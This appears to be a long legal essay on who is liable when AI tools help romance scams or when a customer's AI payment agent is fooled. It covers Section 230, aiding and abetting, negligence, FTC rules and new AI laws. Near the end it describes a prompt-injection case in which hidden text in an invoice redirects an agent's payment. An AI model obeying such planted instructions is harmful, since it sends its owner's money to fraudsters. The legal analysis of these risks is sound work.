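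Asking who supplied the falsehood best fits the test in Roommates.com, which concerns what made the content illegal, not whether the wording was new. This approach is also the hardest to apply because a court would need to compare the user's instructions with the model's output, though a company that runs a chatbot often has records of both.

The best-known American chatbot rulings didn't settle this question because they weren't based on Section 230. In May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia, and a Florida judge let a case over a teenager's suicide proceed against Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters.

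Congress could settle the matter. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed the immunity for claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. Its rule was clear but crude, because a company would have lost its immunity even if its AI had only corrected the punctuation in a scammer's messages.

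### Four ways an AI could help Mark

Suppose Carol could sue in California, and that the only question was whether Section 230 protected the company whose AI Mark had used.

**Spelling correction.** Mark writes that his contact overseas needs £5,000, and a writing tool fixes his spelling. The company that runs the tool would very likely be immune, because the lie was complete before the tool changed anything. The Roommates.com opinion uses almost this example. A site that corrects a user's spelling keeps its immunity, but one that deletes the word "not" from a statement that somebody did not steal an artwork loses it, because the edit created the libel. Better English does make Mark more convincing, and a lawyer could use Forrest to argue that improving how a fraud looks is enough to lose immunity. But targeting also makes a fraud more effective, and in Suddeth that didn't defeat immunity.

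**Translation.** A company whose AI translates Mark's messages should keep its immunity under the material contribution test, because the false claims are still his. It would lose that immunity if the test were newness, since every sentence of a translation is new. Even under the material contribution test, it could lose immunity for anything false that the software added, for example by turning "I hope to visit" into "I have booked my flight". Section 230 would therefore probably cover much of the everyday help that scam compounds get from ChatGPT.

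**A message written on the scammer's instructions.** Mark asks the model for an urgent reason to need money, and it makes up a customs officer, a fine and a deadline. This is close to what the Bouck investors alleged, and the company would probably lose its immunity. The answer is less clear if Mark asks only for a warm reply to a woman in Leeds. The only false part of that reply might be the sender's identity, which Mark invented. The advertisements in Bouck promised absurd returns, so their false claims were easy to identify, but most messages in a romance scam only express affection. A company could therefore lose its immunity for the request for money but keep it for the two months of messages that made Carol willing to pay.

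**A persona that continues unprompted.** Mark chooses a name, an age and a life story, and the service then writes to Carol every morning without waiting for him. It asks about her mother's operation and invents a reason for cancelling a visit. No other person wrote those messages or read them before she did. Because the service chose the words, its claim to immunity is the weakest of the four, even if it didn't know Mark was a scammer. It could still cite Carafano and argue that he chose the character.

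The persona service might also argue that the messages were information provided by "another", the larger company whose model it rents. The larger company would reply that the service had instructed the model to pose as a man called Mark. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in part" for creating content counts as its provider, so both could lose their immunity. The service has the weaker position because it designed the characters and decided that they should write to people unprompted, while the larger company may have supplied the same model, without those instructions, to thousands of other businesses.

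### What a victim gains when the immunity fails

A victim who defeats the company's immunity defense still has to prove her case. Roommates.com lost immunity for its questionnaire in 2008 but won the lawsuit in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that housing discrimination laws didn't apply to people choosing a roommate.

Carol would still have to show that the AI company had done something the law forbids, such as carelessly failing to protect her or knowingly helping Mark, and that this had caused her loss. If Mark wrote some of the messages himself, the company could argue that those were the ones that persuaded her. If she couldn't rebut that argument, the company would win even without immunity.

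Even so, losing the immunity early in a case is expensive for a company, and it became more expensive in August 2026. Meta had tried to appeal immediately when a trial judge refused to dismiss parts of a group of lawsuits about harm to young users. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and doesn't give a company the right to avoid being sued. A company that fails to get a case dismissed must therefore normally wait for a final judgment to appeal, unless the trial judge agrees to an earlier appeal.

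Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that courts have been gradually weakening Section 230 for years. This is a little overstated, because judges can still dismiss a case at the start, as Seeborg did in Suddeth. But the Ninth Circuit's ruling matters a lot for AI companies, whose cases will often depend on disputed facts about what the software wrote. A small persona service might have to settle because it couldn't afford to litigate to a judgment. If many companies settle, it could be years before an appeals court decides whether Section 230 covers generated text.

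## When is the supplier of an AI tool liable for a customer's scam?

The supplier of an AI tool is usually liable for a customer's scam only if it knew about the scam or had good reason to know. A victim who sues for aiding and abetting generally has to prove actual knowledge, while the FTC can act on somewhat less. This requirement applies even when the supplier has no immunity for what its software wrote, and few of the new AI laws change it.

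### Aiding and abetting

Under aiding and abetting, the main form of secondary liability in American law, a company is liable if it knows that someone is committing a wrong and substantially helps them do it. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) shows how hard this is to prove against a company that serves the general public.

In 2017 a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a 2016 statute that covers anyone who aids and abets terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their services to recruit and raise money, had recommended its posts through their algorithms, and had removed too few of them.

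The Court took its test from Halberstam v. Welch, a 1983 case, which requires that:

- someone else committed a wrongful act that caused an injury
- the defendant was generally aware of playing a part in something unlawful
- the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act

In Halberstam, a woman kept the books for her partner, a burglar, and helped him sell what he stole. The court held her liable for a murder he committed during a burglary, although she hadn't known about it, because she was so deeply involved in the enterprise.

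The family in Taamneh met the first two requirements, but the justices unanimously held that the family failed the last. The platforms had treated ISIS like any other user, and their algorithms matched any content with whoever was likely to view it. The family mainly complained that the companies had failed to act, which the Court called "passive nonfeasance", a phrase Zelle's operator later used in its own defence. The family couldn't identify any duty to cut off customers who misused a communications service, and hadn't linked the platforms to the nightclub attack itself.

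The same reasoning protects the company behind a general chatbot. OpenAI knows that scam compounds use ChatGPT, because it has published reports about it. But Carol would have to show that OpenAI knew about Mark's fraud, or something close to it, and went on helping him. OpenAI's record of banning accounts would be evidence that it wasn't a willing participant.

An AI tool gives more help than a social network, since it writes something new for each customer. That should make substantial assistance easier to prove, and the Court said that strong evidence of assistance can make up for weaker evidence of knowledge, and vice versa. It is harder to decide what counts as a company's knowledge. Mark's instructions might make the fraud obvious, but perhaps no employee has read them, and courts haven't settled whether unread records are enough. Carol's case would be stronger if the company's own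 monitoring had flagged the conversation and an employee had seen the alert.

Taamneh interpreted a terrorism statute, so it doesn't bind a state court deciding a fraud claim, though it may influence one. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* suggests that the ruling could clarify what aiding and abetting means wherever a statute leaves it undefined. California's courts also require actual knowledge of the specific wrong. But in Casey v. U.S. Bank (2005), a California appeals court said that ordinary banking services can be substantial assistance if the bank knows they are helping a particular fraud. A supplier in California therefore can't escape liability merely by showing that it offered everyone the same service.

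Direct Sales v. United States, a 1943 Supreme Court case, is an example of a guilty supplier, and a later opinion reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) contrasts it with Taamneh. Direct Sales was a mail-order drug company that supplied a doctor named John Tate. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but Direct Sales sold Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much of the drug. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the authorities had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

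### Does a supplier have to act on complaints?

Carol's claim would be stronger if other victims had complained to the persona service about Mark. But in Cox v. Sony, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court held that a supplier can receive many complaints and still not be liable. Some customers of Cox, an internet provider, used their connections to pirate music. Over roughly two years, a monitoring company working for Sony sent Cox more than 163,000 notices identifying those connections, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion before the Supreme Court's decision.

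The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for a customer's copyright infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. For over 50 years, appeals courts had applied a looser standard, under which it was enough to know about infringement and contribute materially to it. Law professor Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected that standard.

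Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had needlessly limited secondary liability. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) quote her view that earlier cases had left room in copyright law for theories such as aiding and abetting. The ruling removes that theory only from copyright cases, if she reads it correctly, and a fraud victim can still use it.

Lawyers for AI companies will cite Cox anyway, and Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* mentions potential implications for generative AI services. Two differences weaken the comparison. Cox supplied internet connections to whole households, so cutting one off would have punished people who had pirated nothing, whereas closing Mark's account with the persona service would affect only Mark. The service also wrote Mark's messages, while Cox only carried its customers' data.

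The Supreme Court limited aiding-and-abetting liability again in June 2026, when it ruled against members of the Falun Gong religious movement who had sued Cisco over human rights abuses in China. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported the winning side, describes the ruling as concerning liability under federal law in *In WLF Victory, Supreme Court Rejects Expansion of Aiding-and-Abetting Liability* (2026). The ruling shouldn't affect a fraud claim under state law, but it suggests that the justices are wary of holding suppliers responsible for what their customers do.

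Carol would find it even harder to win in England. English law generally makes a supplier liable for a customer's wrong only if the two shared a common plan, so knowingly helping the customer isn't enough by itself. In a 1988 case, the House of Lords held that the electronics company Amstrad wasn't liable for selling a twin-deck cassette recorder that customers could use to copy music illegally.

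### Negligence

Carol would not have to prove what the company knew if she sued for negligence. She could argue that the company was careless because it never checked whether one character was courting a dozen women. But she would struggle to establish that the company owed her a duty of care, because courts rarely require a business to protect strangers from its customers.

The closest precedents concern banks that gave credit cards to identity thieves. In Huggins v. Citibank (2003), Huggins, whose name a thief had used, argued that the banks should have checked who was applying. South Carolina's highest court refused to recognise a claim for "negligent enablement of imposter fraud", because he wasn't the banks' customer and his connection to them was too remote. Carol has no more connection to the persona service than Huggins had to the banks. A federal court in Tennessee took the opposite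 view of such claims in Wolfe v. MBNA (2007), partly because identity theft was such a foreseeable result of poor checks.

The bigger problem is probably that Carol's loss was financial. Negligence law mainly protects people from injury and property from damage, and courts usually refuse claims for money alone because one careless act can cost an unlimited number of people money. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost trade when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as between an adviser and a client who relies on the advice, but Carol never dealt with the company.

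The company would also argue that Mark's crime, rather than its own carelessness, caused the loss. A criminal's deliberate act often breaks the chain of causation, but not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A 2003 New Hampshire case, Remsburg v. Docusearch, is encouraging for victims on this point. An investigation firm sold a man the address of a woman's workplace, and he went there and killed her. The court held that the firm owed her a duty of care, even though she was a stranger to it, because stalking was a foreseeable risk of selling such information. Fraud is just as foreseeable a risk of selling fake romantic partners. But Docusearch involved a death, so it doesn't help Carol overcome the rule against claims for purely financial loss.

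### The FTC's impersonation rule

A regulator can avoid most of these obstacles. The FTC enforces Section 5, a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and doesn't have to prove that a company owed a duty to any particular victim. Under its "means and instrumentalities" theory, a company that gives others the means to deceive the public is itself breaking the law. In one case, a court held a clockmaker liable for letting another firm use its famous trademark, knowing that the firm was using it to mislead buyers, and doing nothing to stop it.

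Since the Supreme Court limited its powers in 2021, the FTC has had trouble getting money back for victims. It can still go straight to court for refunds and civil penalties if a company has broken one of its specific rules. One of these, the impersonation rule in force since April 2024, covers only people who pose as a government body or a business. Mark posed as a private individual, so the rule doesn't apply to him.

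When the FTC published that rule, it also proposed two additions in *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). One would have banned impersonating an individual, "real or fictitious", and mentioned dating profiles. The other would have made it illegal to supply goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that someone would use them for unlawful impersonation. The agency added this knowledge requirement after trade groups objected that an earlier draft without it would make innocent suppliers strictly liable.

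The supplier provision could have covered both developers and deployers. In her February 2024 *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan, who then chaired the FTC, explained the reasoning with the example of a developer who knew or should have known that scammers would use its tool to make deepfakes of tax officials. She argued that the companies best placed to stop such misuse should bear some responsibility for it. Consumer groups wanted the rule to cover AI developers and deployers, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Supports FTC Extension of Impersonation Rule*.

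In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier provision "at this time", but it scheduled a hearing on the ban on impersonating individuals. That ban evidently hasn't taken effect either, since the rule's title still mentioned only government and businesses in September 2026. That month the FTC (2026) asked for comments on whether to update the rule to cover the role of platforms. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's concern about platforms that "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", legitimate or not.

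A request like this is the first step towards a rule. The existing rule took more than two years to get from that step to publication. The new effort is aimed mainly at companies that carry scam advertisements, so even if it succeeds, the resulting rule might not cover a persona service.

### The Rytr case

The FTC has applied its theory to an AI writing tool once, and later reversed its position. Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, one of which generated "testimonials and reviews". A subscriber chose a tone, typed a few words and got a finished review. According to the FTC's September 2024 *Complaint*, one user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the software wrote that the reviewer's dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

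The agency alleged that such reviews would almost certainly be false for whoever posted them. It also said that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and that one had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another had generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a single month. The complaint said the function had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and the final order in December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

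TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that the FTC hadn't accused Rytr of making misleading statements or of knowing about fake reviews. It warned that makers of word processors could face similar cases. According to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*, the agency replied that its case was "narrowly focused" on the facts, including the enormous number of reviews some subscribers had produced.

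Andrew Ferguson, one of two commissioners who voted against the case, made an argument similar to TechNet's. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he said that the theory would condemn anyone who sells pencils, printers or smartphones, because somebody could use those to deceive people too. An honest customer might use Rytr's software for a first draft and correct it before posting. He also pointed out that the complaint didn't identify any published review that the software had written.

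Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the agency cancelled the order by two votes to none. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that a supplier can be liable in at least three situations:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they pass on to consumers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the product to break the law.

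The agency found that the complaint against Rytr fit none of these. It also said that the order burdened AI innovation, which President Trump had told agencies to avoid doing.

Ferguson's criticism is fair, since the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew what its customers did with the reviews. But he gave too little weight to the usage records. Nobody honestly reviews 39,200 replica handbags and watches in a month, which is more than 1,200 a day. The FTC would have had a stronger case if it had alleged that Rytr saw those totals and kept serving the accounts. It could then have asked for an order making Rytr cut off such customers, which would have left the review-writing function available to honest ones.

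Khan and Ferguson disagreed about Rytr, but both would hold a supplier liable if it had reason to know of a customer's fraud. The FTC can therefore still act against a persona service that ignores clear evidence, but it now wants more evidence than before. In 2025, it did not consider high usage enough, at least without proof that customers had published the reviews they generated with Rytr.

### What the new laws on AI add

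| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it reaches | Could it get Carol's money back? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act's disclosure duties | Applied since 2 August 2026 | The company offering the AI system, for AI that talks to people; whoever uses the system, for deepfakes | Not directly, because the penalties are fines |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have reached both developers and deployers | It would have made fault easier to prove |
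| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 | Developers, and deployers that sell the system as their own or substantially modify it | No, because it excludes purely financial loss |
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Both | Only if she can prove the rest of her claim |
| US AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, not law | Mainly developers, and deployers that modify or misuse a system | Possibly |
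| US RISE Act | Senate bill, not law | Developers | No, because it would limit their liability |

The AI Act comes closest to addressing what Mark did. A company that offers an AI system meant to talk directly to people must design it so that they are told they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. If Carol lived in Ireland and the persona service wrote to her automatically every morning, the service would have to make sure she was told that a machine was writing. If it only drafted replies for Mark to copy and send, it could argue that its software talked to Mark, not her.

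The deepfake duty would probably bind only Mark, as the deployer. It also covers only images, audio and video that resemble real people, things or events, so a generated face that resembles no real person may fall outside it. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation, but a national court might let a victim rely on a breach in a claim under national law.

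The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. It would have allowed courts to presume, in some circumstances, that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output, and to order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal after concluding that the member states and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree.

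Its companion, the Product Liability Directive, did pass. It applies strict liability to software, including AI, and the manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the harm. That would answer the argument that Mark caused the loss. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. If the scam left the victim with a medically recognised psychological illness and she could prove that the software was defective, she could claim for the illness but not for the £30,000.

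Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So if the persona service's software invented a customs fine without any instruction from Mark, the service couldn't blame the software. It could still argue that it owed Carol no duty, that it couldn't have foreseen the fraud or that something else caused her loss.

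The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective design or missing warnings. Unlike the European directive, it counts financial injury as harm, which would remove the biggest obstacle to Carol's negligence claim. She would still have to show that a defect in the system caused her loss. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would instead protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients. Mark isn't that kind of customer, so the bill would make little difference to romance scams. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

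### The persona service and what it knew

Suppose first that the persona service had no warning. Mark paid with an ordinary card and created one character, and nobody complained about him. Carol would lose a claim for aiding and abetting because the service didn't know about the fraud. Her negligence claim would probably fail too, because the service owed her no duty and she lost only money. The FTC would have little basis for a case as long as the service had real, honest uses, such as writing fiction or practising conversation.

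Now suppose that another woman wrote to the service after Carol's second transfer. She attached screenshots of the same character, with the same photograph and story about a contact overseas, asking her for money. An employee read the message and did nothing, and the software kept writing to Carol. Carol's case would be much stronger than the plaintiffs' cases in Taamneh or Cox, because the service knew about one particular fraud and kept producing the lies that fraud depended on.

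Carol could probably recover only what she paid after the complaint arrived, because the service hadn't knowingly helped Mark before then. That would be £20,000 of her £30,000, leaving aside anything her bank refunded. The service would dispute how much it learned from the complaint. A vague message that Mark was "a fake" would prove little on a site full of invented characters. If nobody had opened the message, Carol would struggle to prove actual knowledge, though she could argue that the company deliberately avoided finding out. The FTC would have a stronger case than Carol because it needs to show only that the service had reason to know.

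In the last version, the service looks for customers who want to deceive people for money. It advertises on forums where scammers trade advice, promises that one worker can carry on thirty romances at once, and supplies a list of made-up emergencies that require a bank transfer. It would be liable on almost any theory. It has encouraged fraud and tailored its product to that purpose, which would satisfy even the strict test in Cox. The FTC could call the product inherently deceptive. Carol might not have to show that the service knew of Mark, because the Supreme Court accepted in Taamneh that someone can be so deeply and deliberately involved in an illegal enterprise that he is liable for each act. She would still need evidence that the service's messages helped to persuade her.

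Real marketing would probably be less blatant. A promise that "nobody will know it's AI" might attract scammers, but it would also attract shy men who want help with flirting. They would be deceiving the women they write to without trying to take their money, so the slogan alone wouldn't prove that the supplier meant to help with fraud.

The larger company that supplies the language model is harder to hold liable in all three versions. It doesn't know about Mark unless somebody passes on the complaint or its own monitoring identifies him among the service's customers. It would be easier to hold liable in the last version if it had reviewed the service's business before giving it access, or had read instructions telling the model to invent emergencies. If the service runs on a downloaded model, a complaint that arrives after the model's release can hardly make the developer an accomplice.

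## Who bears the loss when a customer's AI agent is fooled?

Nobody knows yet. In Britain, the customer may not qualify for a refund under either of two rules, because she let the agent make payments but the fraudster never deceived her personally. In the United States, large banks have rewritten their terms to put the loss on the customer, but it is unclear whether those terms are enforceable.

### An invoice with hidden text

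Arzu Abbasova explains the problem with an invented example in her December 2026 commentary for RUSI. A very small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details. This is called prompt injection. It works because a language model reads its user's instructions and the invoice as one run of text and can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. The agent pays the fraudster, although the owner hasn't clicked on a malicious link or approved the payment.

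Suppose the invoice was for £900. If the payment was unauthorised, the owner's bank must promptly refund all of it. If it was authorised, she can try to claim under the reimbursement requirement, which covers businesses as small as hers. If the claim succeeds, her bank would refund at least £800, because it can deduct an excess of up to £100.

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. A customer can consent in advance without approving each transaction, so her bank will argue that she consented when she set up the agent. She will reply that she agreed to pay her suppliers, not to let a stranger redirect the money. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the British law firm Ashfords, suggests asking whether the agent stayed "within the substance of the authority it was given". The answer would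 depend heavily on what she told the agent to do.

| What the owner did | Was the £900 payment authorised? | Her refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told the agent to pay existing suppliers, using bank details she had checked | Probably not | £900 |
| Told the agent to pay any invoice under £1,000, using the details on it | Probably | At least £800 if fooling the agent counts as deceiving her, otherwise nothing |
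| Read the false invoice and paid it herself | Yes | At least £800 |

Even a narrow instruction may not protect the customer, because the bank may never have seen it. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the customer authorised. If the agent logs in with her password, its payments look like hers. Ashfords advises providers to keep a record of the customer's instruction, the permissions in force and the information the agent relied on. Without that record, she would struggle to prove what she had allowed.

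The bank's terms matter too. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects disputes to depend on how the rules on consent interact with the customer's duty to follow her bank's terms and with the rules on who pays for unauthorised transactions. A British bank can refuse to refund even an unauthorised payment if the customer broke its terms deliberately or through gross negligence. So an owner who gave an agent her password, against the bank's terms, could be refused a refund even if she had not consented to the payment.

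### Can a fraudster deceive a consumer by deceiving her software?

The reimbursement requirement defines an APP scam as one in which a fraudster uses dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money to somebody she didn't intend to pay. Read literally, this definition excludes the invoice case, because the fraudster manipulated only the agent. Banks can also argue that customers are expected to consider warnings and answer questions, and that a bank can't talk a customer out of a payment she doesn't know about. If the requirement included such cases, banks would also be covering the failures of software they didn't choose.

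The argument for the wider reading is better. The rule counts very small companies as consumers, and a fraudster can only deceive a company by deceiving whoever acts for it. If a bookkeeper fell for the invoice, the bank would presumably accept that the scammer had deceived the company. It is a fairly small step to treat an AI agent doing the bookkeeper's job in the same way. The literal reading would also let the bank treat the agent's decision as the owner's to show that she had consented, but not count it as hers when deciding whether anyone had deceived her.

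Abbasova warns that if a fake invoice fools an AI agent into paying, the payment may count as authorised and so fall outside the protections for unauthorised payments. The protections for people tricked into paying may not apply either, because no human was deceived. The agent's owner would then recover nothing, although she would have recovered most of the money if the invoice had fooled her instead.

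A romance scam victim will often avoid this gap because the scammer deceived her, not just her agent. If Mark's lies led Carol to tell her agent to send him up to £5,000 whenever he needed it, he deceived Carol, and it makes no difference that software sent the money. The gap matters only if he fooled the agent alone, perhaps with hidden text in a message it read. In that case, if she had let the agent pay only her household bills, she could argue that the payment to Mark was unauthorised.

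### When the assistant only recommends a fake shop

In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT linking to copies of two British retailers' websites, Russell & Bromley's and Dunelm's, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*. The fake shops offered discounts of up to 80%. Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January and no longer had its own website, but customers were probably still searching for one, Ask Silver's Anna Jones said in comments reported by Futurism. OpenAI removed the fake sites from its search index, according to TechSpot.

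The security company F-Secure describes a similar failure involving a sweater in a bogus "retirement sale". ChatGPT mentioned some bad reviews and suggested paying by credit card, but it repeated the seller's claim that only six were left. These are a few examples from organisations whose business is fighting scams, so they don't show how often ChatGPT makes this mistake.

The refund rules work much better in this case because the customer decides to pay. If a British shopper pays the fake shop by bank transfer, the reimbursement requirement covers her loss because the website deceived her. If she pays by card, she can ask her card company to reverse the payment. But if she let an agent do the shopping and it paid the same shop by bank transfer, she would be in the same position as the business owner.

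The shopper could also try suing OpenAI for careless advice. Her claim would be stronger in one respect than Carol's claim against the persona service, because she dealt with the company directly and relied on its answer. She would still have to show that OpenAI had been careless and that it was reasonable to rely on a general chatbot without checking the shop. In the United States, OpenAI could claim Section 230 immunity for links to other people's websites.

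### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company has a weaker defence when its own chatbot misleads a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after his grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Lerners, a Canadian law firm, quotes the chatbot's answer, which gave him 90 days from the date of the ticket to apply. It also linked to the airline's real policy, which didn't allow late applications, but Moffatt hadn't opened the link.

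Law360 reports that the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) explains that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal also held that customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another.

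The decision is weak authority. It didn't come from a court, and the law professor Steve Hedley called it "low-level" and only superficially analysed (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). But its central point is hard to dispute, and the Munich court took a similar view when it later treated Google's AI summaries as Google's own content. Negligence claims for purely financial loss usually fail, but Moffatt's succeeded because he was a customer who relied on what the company had told him.

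So if Carol asked her bank's chatbot whether Mark's account was safe and it wrongly told her that the bank had verified him, she would have a good claim. The Air Canada decision may help her less when the agent is hers. A bank could argue that if Air Canada must answer for its chatbot, a customer must answer for the agent she sends to the bank. That argument is much stronger against a large company than against Carol, who can't test or correct the software.

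### What banks, card companies and regulators say

In October 2026 three of the largest American banks said they would restrict outside AI agents (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). JPMorgan Chase said it would block them until it had built tools to protect customers from "rogue agents". Citi doesn't let them log in or make transactions, though customers can share read-only account information through some providers. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and thinks a human should approve money leaving an account.

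Banks have another reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on their non-interest-bearing deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, nearly half of what they earn. The fraud risk is still real, but the potential cost is a reason to be sceptical if banks say that no safe form of access is possible.

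Citi updated its user agreement to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that major banks are telling customers that the customer will bear the loss even if someone hacks the agent.

The American banks have some support in the 1978 Act's exception for payments by someone to whom the customer gave her card or code. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for large banks, argues in a paper that this exception may leave her liable for payments she never intended an agent to make. She could reply that the fraudster started the transfer, using the agent as his tool, and that she never gave him her code. Wagman (2026) makes the customer's case well in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its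 decisions?*, arguing that authorizing an agent to spend does not authorize it to judge.

Banks can't settle this dispute by contract, because consumers can't waive their rights under the Act. In December 2026 California was examining whether the new terms unfairly shift losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

Card companies are more welcoming, perhaps because they earn fees on purchases. American Express is extending its card protections to agents' purchases that reflect what the customer verifiably wanted, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. That should help if an agent buys the wrong thing. The outcome is less clear if the agent buys exactly what the customer asked for, but from a fake shop. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*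 finds that all four global card networks have frameworks for agent payments, but no consensus on who pays when a payment goes wrong.

Software companies are also disclaiming the risk. The security company PromptArmor found that Splunk's terms exclude liability for its AI agents except in cases such as gross negligence, and that Docker's terms require customers to cover Docker's losses if someone sues Docker. PromptArmor also found that JPMorgan's terms require an agent to identify itself, and it considers some terms of this kind nearly impossible to follow.

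British regulators have mostly asked questions so far. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority said it would consider whether agent payments need new rules (Payment Expert, 2026). That month the competition regulator confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases made through agents. In July the Treasury began consulting on whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability should change (Simmons & Simmons, *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation*, 2026). The consultation closed on 6 October. The government wants industry to develop standards but is open to legislating. Freshfields (2026) asks whether banks' duty to deliver good outcomes for customers requires them to accommodate agents. If it does, a ban like the American banks' might be harder to sustain in Britain.

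American regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to Albu. US officials also think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise an agent and who is liable for its mistakes.

### Who should pay?

An AI agent can't bear the loss, because software has no legal responsibility or money of its own. In a survey of fraud and risk managers reported by Digital Transactions, 39% would hold the AI provider responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank. Such managers often work for banks and merchants, so many of them have a reason to prefer that someone else pay. "AI provider" could mean the company that offers the agent or the developer of the model inside it.

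The argument for making the customer bear some of the loss is that she chose the agent, benefits from it and set its limits. If she never bore any loss, she would have less reason to cap its payments or keep it away from her savings. This argument is strongest if she ignored a clear warning and gave the agent unlimited access. It is weak in the invoice case, where the owner had set a sensible limit of £1,000 and could not test whether her agent would obey hidden text.

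The customer's bank can see that a payment is going to a new account and can hold it until she confirms. The bank that receives the money can freeze it. British banks with poor records improved a good deal once they had to cover scam losses. But a bank that can't tell an agent from a customer, and doesn't know the agent's instructions, might respond to liability by refusing to deal with agents at all.

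The best argument for making the deployer, the company that offers the agent, bear the loss is that it controls the step that failed. It could make the agent check with the owner before paying changed bank details, which would have stopped this fraud at almost no cost. It also keeps the records of what the agent read and did. If the deployer is licensed to start payments from customers' bank accounts, Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, consider it responsible for what its system does, even autonomously. Ashfords warn that making providers pay for every unexpected outcome could make useful automation uneconomic. That objection is fair when a customer gave vague instructions and dislikes the result, but not when the agent followed a fraudster's instructions.

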